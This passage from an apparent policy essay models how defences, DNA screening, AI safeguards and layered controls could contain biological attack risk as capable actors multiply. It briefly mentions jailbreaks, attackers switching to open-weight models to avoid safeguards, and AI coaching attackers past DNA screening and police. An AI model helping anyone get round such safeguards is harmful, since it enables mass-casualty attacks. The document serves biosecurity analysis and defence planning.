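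In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos accepted that defences could greatly reduce the number of people able to end civilisation, because someone whose weapon has stopped working no longer counts as one of them. But he gave several reasons to doubt that the reduction would last.

Attacks can come in series, each needing a different defence. If biology allowed a million kinds of attack and each took a year to counter, civilisation would be vulnerable for a million years. Influenza A alone has about 880 million possible variants that differ from the original in two letters of its genetic code, though only a few of them would behave differently.

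Sotos also pointed out that inventing a defence is not enough. Unless people have been vaccinated beforehand, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the organism, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, all before the disease takes hold. If there are six steps and each has a 90% chance of being done in time, the chance that all six will succeed is only 53%.

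Finally, leaders may decide too late or wrongly, and an attacker could deliberately disrupt their decisions. Letting everyone treat themselves would avoid this, but Sotos thought it would require more trust in the population than any government has yet shown.

These are strong objections to relying on vaccines and drugs. They are weaker against masks and clean air, because there are far fewer routes of infection than there are viruses. A filter that removes one airborne virus will remove the next, and it works before anyone has identified the virus and without a decision by a president or a health minister. But the routes of infection include food, water, touch and insect bites as well as air, and filters do nothing for most of them.

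Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object that defence would have to succeed against every type of weapon of mass destruction. They think this is too much to expect, because some weapons, particularly biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. They are writing about a world in which terrorists have powerful AI systems, and they would rather halt the development of such systems than rely on defences.

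Barnett and Scher's requirement is right for attacks that would end civilisation, since one gap is enough for such an attack to succeed. Partial defences still save lives in lesser attacks, as Barnett and Scher partly concede when they say that the approach might avoid some risks. The number of lives saved depends on whether attackers switch weapons. Suppose there are three equally deadly and equally common kinds of attack, and defences prevent 90% of the deaths from two of them. Total deaths fall by 60%. If half the attackers who would have used those two methods switch to the third, total deaths fall by only 30%.

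### Building the defences first

Bostrom proposed a principle of *differential technological development*: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order still matters. Ideally, a defence arrives before the weapon it protects against, or as soon as possible afterwards. He advised scientists not to work on cheaper ways of enriching uranium with lasers and to think twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines. He wanted to speed up other technologies, including better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

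In Sotos's model, the ten-year risk of catastrophe is about 1% with 10,000 capable actors, as calculated earlier. With a million, the risk reaches 1% after 37 days. Society could therefore spend ten years fitting filters at fairly low risk if it started when there were 10,000 capable actors, but not if it waited until there were a million.

Differential development requires people to tell in advance which technologies are dangerous, and many are both dangerous and protective. The equipment that makes vaccines quickly may also help somebody make a virus. Bostrom himself did not think the principle could solve the problem alone if a weapon stayed easier to make than to stop, which he suggested may be true of nuclear weapons.

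Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, agrees that defences should come first, provided they do not concentrate power. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for "defensive acceleration", which means developing such defences quickly. He objects to Bostrom's "freedom tags" because the authorities in charge can be the source of the danger. They can also be wrong, and he cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air.

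Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time, filters greatly reduce the spread before most people do anything, and pocket devices can detect the new virus within a day or so of its sequencing. About 60% of people wear a mask when their device finds the virus and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak disappears within two months.

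Whether this would work depends on how contagious the virus is. An outbreak dies out when R, the average number of people each patient infects, is below 1. Suppose R would otherwise be 3, roughly its value for early COVID-19, and filters halve it to 1.5. If 60% of people also wear masks that halve both the amount of virus they breathe out and the amount they breathe in, R roughly halves again, to 0.7, and the outbreak ends. For a virus as contagious as measles, with an R of about 15, the same measures would leave R at 3.7, and the virus would still spread fast.

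The objection Buterin took most seriously was that dangerous AI systems could arrive within a few years, which may be too soon for society to build these defences. He would first try making people legally liable for the harm AI systems do. If that proved too weak, he would support building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to give defenders time to prepare. So even a leading advocate of defence thinks defence may have to be combined with controls on the dangerous technology.

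### Defences at the three stages

At the specialist stage, it is hard to justify these defences by the threat of attack alone. Suppose there are 500 capable people, each still with a one in ten million chance of attacking in a given year, and that no attempts are intercepted and a successful attack would kill a million people. The expected toll is then 50 deaths a year worldwide, so a defence that halved the deaths per attack would save 25 people a year. But the same filters and laboratories would also reduce ordinary influenza and natural pandemics, which kill far more people. This added benefit is the best reason to start early, since the defences take years to build.

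By the practitioner stage, with 50,000 capable actors, the same defence would save 2,500 people a year and cost no more than before. But deaths per attack would have to fall from a million to 10,000 to keep the total toll at its earlier level. Vaccines that arrive after a year are unlikely to achieve that, but masks, early detection and clean air together might, if the virus is not much more contagious than COVID-19.

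At the public stage, with five million capable actors, deaths per attack would have to fall to 100 to hold the risk steady. This is possible in principle because the size of an epidemic changes abruptly as R, the average number of people each patient infects, passes one. If an attacker infects 1,000 people and R is 1.1, the virus would eventually reach about 18% of the world's population, more than a billion people, unless something else stopped it. If R is 0.9, the outbreak ends after about 10,000 infections, which means 100 deaths at a death rate of 1%. Clean air and good hygiene that kept R below one in everyday life would therefore hold the risk steady at this stage, even if nobody noticed the attack in time. No country is close to this, and the virus could keep circulating wherever buildings had no filters.

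Remedies designed for one virus protect people less well as attacks become more frequent. Five million capable actors would make about one attempt every two years, and 50 million would make five a year. If each attempt used a new virus and each vaccine took 326 days to develop, 50 million actors would keep developers working on four or five vaccines at once. Software companies would face the same problem with security fixes, though they can write and release them much faster.

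Defences that made survivable 99 of every 100 attacks that could end civilisation would cut the ten-year risk at the public stage from 99.3% to 4.9%. This assumes attackers choose their methods without knowing what the defences can stop. But filters and vaccines are public knowledge, so a competent attacker could look for a method that gets past them, such as a disease carried by insects.

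## Combining measures, and the order in which they are needed

No existing counter-measure would hold the risk steady by itself as the number of capable actors grew from hundreds to millions. Several together might, because each would have to stop only the attempts that got past the others.

### How layers multiply

Suppose an attacker has to get past an AI developer's safeguards and a check on DNA orders, and avoid being reported to the police. Suppose also that each of these three layers stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. If the layers fail independently, then 100 of 1,000 attempts get past the first, ten get past the second, and one gets past the third. At the public stage, where the expected number of attempts in Sotos's model is five in ten years, the ten-year risk would fall from 99.3% to 0.5%.

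If one attacker in a hundred is skilled enough to defeat every layer, each layer can still stop 90% of attempts overall by stopping slightly more than 90% of everyone else's. But about 11 attempts in 1,000 now succeed, ten of them by the skilled attackers, and the ten-year risk is about 5%. In the worst case, the same 10% of attackers defeat every layer. Then 100 attempts in 1,000 succeed, the second and third layers add nothing, and the risk is 39%.

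A fourth layer of the same kind would cut successes tenfold if the layers were independent. If one attacker in a hundred could beat every layer, the fourth would cut successes only from about 10.7 per 1,000 to 10.1. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this problem, because each stops 90% of attempts in every version of the example. To detect it, testers would have to send the same skilled team against all the layers in turn.

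Some measures would probably fail together. An insider like Bruce Ivins could pass a staff check, satisfy a DNA supplier and qualify for a less restricted AI model, because all three rely on credentials. Air filters do not, so they would not fail for the same reason. AI could also help an attacker defeat several measures. Righetti considers an "AI Ops Coach" ability, which would help an attacker both get around DNA screening and avoid the police. Until now, a lone attacker would have had to be good at both.

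The factors that make attacks more likely multiply too. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if 10% of science graduates can synthesise a virus, and below 33,000 if one graduate in a million tries each year. If both happen, expected deaths exceed 100,000. The effects of modest measures at several points compound in the same way. Halving each of the number of capable people, the share who try, the share who get through and the deaths per attack would cut expected deaths to a sixteenth.

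### A forecast for two measures together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) estimated what two of these measures might achieve together. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

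The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Some of the other abilities the institute asked about raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The institute then asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, but at 0.4% if two measures were in place. Under the first, developers would have to keep the weights of the most advanced models closed and guard against *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to give answers it should refuse. Under the second, major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

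Together, the two measures removed about nine tenths of the added risk. The institute's summary gives only this combined figure. If each measure removed the same share independently of the other, that share would be about two thirds.

The forecast assumes that the most capable models stay closed. If open-weight models caught up within months, as they have in hacking, attackers could use one to avoid the safeguards, but they would still need DNA. If screening alone removed two thirds of the added risk, the total risk would be about 0.6%, twice the original level. If the experts were relying mainly on models staying closed, the risk would return almost to 1.25%. The 0.4% forecast is therefore best read as covering the period before open-weight models catch up. After that, the remaining benefit depends on screening.

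### How far to trust the forecasters

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested this and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The condition that was expected to raise the risk to 1.5% had therefore been met before the study came out.

Specialists had underestimated how quickly AI would pass written tests, but in a later survey they overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI. The median prediction was that 27% of those with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. The virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 40%.

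The second group put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3% before seeing the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. Neither figure is higher than the first study's starting point, although AI had by then passed the test that was expected to raise the risk fivefold. The two groups were not the same, and the second survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. But the comparison suggests that people are poor at predicting how a future event will change their beliefs.

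The medians also don't show how widely participants disagreed. In the second survey, a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Their estimates included laboratory accidents, which measures aimed at attackers may not prevent.

Such forecasts are hard to improve because there is little to check them against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on hacking can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while sophisticated modern biological attacks have almost never been attempted. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists checking expert estimates against real outcomes as an unsolved problem. The finding that two measures at different points in an attack would achieve a lot is more believable than any of the percentages, because it depends only on the experts' understanding of what an attacker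 has to do.

### Delay, detect, defend

Even good controls may only postpone the danger, so what happens during the delay matters. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that governments hold back the means of causing pandemics until the whole world could reliably contain one.

Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skill to assemble a virus by the simplest published methods. They lacked a target, because nobody had publicly identified a virus that would credibly cause a new pandemic. If a well-meaning laboratory published one, thousands of people would immediately become able to start a pandemic. Esvelt therefore proposed a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, against the small set of experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic. He argued that vaccine research does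 not need them. He also wanted research institutions to carry insurance against catastrophes, so that insurers would have to price the risk, and he wanted every DNA order screened.

These steps cannot work forever. Esvelt cited research finding that a typical advance in biotechnology takes about five years to spread from a leading laboratory to undergraduates, and 12 or 13 to high school students. In the meantime, governments would build a network to detect any spreading organism, then equip essential workers with protective gear and buildings with germ-killing light. He did not want to rely on vaccines because even the 100-day target for a new one could be too slow. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of Americans within 100 days of its first sequencing.

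Defences could also weaken the motive to attack. Esvelt thought that even people who want mass death for its own sake might give up if they believed any attack they could attempt would fail.

One of the main disputes about this plan is whether there is still a secret to keep. Righetti estimated a chance of about 40% that some already known design could cause an epidemic, and the people who reviewed his estimates were split. If such a design exists, restraint has come too late for that virus. Esvelt would reply that each additional virus still adds to the danger, because an attacker could release several at once.

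His claim that screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold also needs some caution, because it assumes that screening is universal and secure, and because he co-founded the SecureDNA Foundation, which provides the kind of screening system he recommends.

### When to restrict a capability

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, asked when a society should restrict what people can do, instead of limiting the harm or punishing it afterwards. They regard restrictions as blunt, because a developer or supplier usually knows less about a person's purpose than a court does later. They think a restriction is most justified when the later remedies are weak, the possible harm is large, and the restriction can be narrow enough to leave most legitimate use alone. AI systems that predict new toxins are a good candidate for restriction. AI-written scam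 emails are a harder case, because they are difficult for a model to distinguish from ordinary marketing.

They also offer a way to compare benefits and costs. If a restriction either blocks an act completely or leaves it alone, their formula becomes

harm prevented / benefit lost = (total harm from misuse / total value of legitimate use) × (share of misuse blocked / share of legitimate use blocked)

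Suppose customers place ten million DNA orders, each worth $1,000 to society, and one further order would lead to an attack costing $1 billion. Banning all the orders would lose $10 billion to save $1 billion. Screening that blocked 72% of dangerous orders and 1% of harmless ones would prevent $720 million of expected harm and lose $100 million.

The case for a restriction weakens as capability spreads. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, a closed model's refusals block almost no misuse but still hinder honest biologists. Good defences also weaken the case, because the restriction then prevents less harm. This fits Esvelt's plan, in which controls are strictest while the defences are still missing.

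### A timeline

Suppose there are 500 capable actors today, and the number grows tenfold every five years unless something slows it. Each has a one-in-ten-million chance of attempting an attack each year, as in the earlier examples. Society will accept a 0.05% yearly risk of a successful attack.

| Year | Capable actors | Attempts expected per year | Attempts that can be allowed to succeed | Measures to add by then | Start work by |
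|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.00005 | all | vetting, restraint in publishing | already in place |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.0005 | all | none | – |
| 10 | 50,000 | 0.005 | 1 in 10 | DNA screening, safeguards on closed models | year 5 |
| 15 | 500,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 100 | early warning, stocks of respirators | year 10 |
| 20 | 5 million | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | clean air in most buildings | year 10 |

After year 5, society needs to add another independent layer every five years, each stopping 90% of attempts. The last two columns give a judgement of which measures could supply these layers, assuming that air-cleaning systems take ten years to install and the other new measures take five. Five years may be optimistic for screening, which the United States still does not require of every supplier 16 years after issuing its first guidance.

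The early layers also become less effective over time. If open-weight models and home DNA synthesis make the year 10 controls useless by year 20, tips and defences will have to supply all three layers. A government that treats screening as a permanent solution in year 10 will have too few layers in year 20 and no time to build more.

For viruses that might kill millions, though probably not end civilisation, the world is well along this timeline. Esvelt's figure of 30,000 people corresponds to about year 9, and Righetti's central estimate of 89,000 to about year 11. A ten-year programme to clean the air in buildings would have to start about now. Righetti's uncertainty range runs from year 8 to year 15, so a programme started now may already be late.

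At this pace, a control that cuts the number of capable actors tenfold gains five years. Screening that stops 72% of attempts gains a little under three. If screening achieved Esvelt's hundredfold reduction, it would gain ten years, enough time to install the filters and lamps. Closing the gaps in screening is therefore very valuable, even if somebody eventually finds a way around it.

If the number of capable actors grew faster, increasing tenfold every two years, it would go from 500 to five million in eight years, and the work on buildings would have to start two years before year 0. The same 72% screening would then provide only 13 months of delay. An AI release like the one in Righetti's scenario, which raises the number elevenfold, would bring the original timeline forward by five years at once.

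### Measures that undercut one another

Unlike the layers in these examples, real measures can interfere with one another, most clearly when fear of being reported keeps people from getting help. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states before and after they required therapists to act on patients' credible threats, and estimated that the duty raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden their violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. The effect is surprisingly large given how few killers are in therapy, so other differences between the states may explain part of it.

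Vetting can also deter people from seeking medical care. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 pilots, who can lose their medical certificates if they report an illness. About 56% said they had avoided care for fear of losing their certificates, though the true share may be lower because the pilots chose whether to answer. Biologists who need clearance to handle dangerous pathogens face a similar choice between seeking care and protecting their clearance. Neither study examined mass surveillance, which could frighten many more people away from doctors.

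Even a modest effect of this kind can cancel the benefit of surveillance. In the best case described earlier, a treatment programme like Channel prevented 27% of attacks. If surveillance halved the number of people who accepted help, treatment would prevent only about 14%. Surveillance would then have to stop about 16% of the remaining attempts to make up the loss.

AI safeguards can interfere with tips to the police. Anderljung and Hazell note that a developer's records could help the police stop an attack or trace the attacker. But a user who is refused may switch to an open-weight model, which leaves the developer no such records. If a user already seems dangerous, reporting them quickly to the police may be more useful than refusing the request. Anderljung and Hazell also warn that limits on access can shut out academics who would otherwise find a system's flaws.

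Secrecy helps some measures and harms others. Attackers can avoid a check more easily if they know how it works, so Anderljung and Hazell advise against publishing the details. But defences deter attackers only if attackers have heard of them, and outsiders can't easily audit a secret check.

DNA screening conflicts with restraint in publishing, because a list of sequences to block is also a list of dangerous sequences. Esvelt proposes that scientists report a new threat privately to the people who run the screening system, who would add it to the list along with many harmless decoys. The system would compare orders with the list in encrypted form, so that neither suppliers nor customers could read the list. This would let a discovery strengthen the controls without spreading the knowledge, provided that scientists trusted the people who kept the list and none of those people leaked it.
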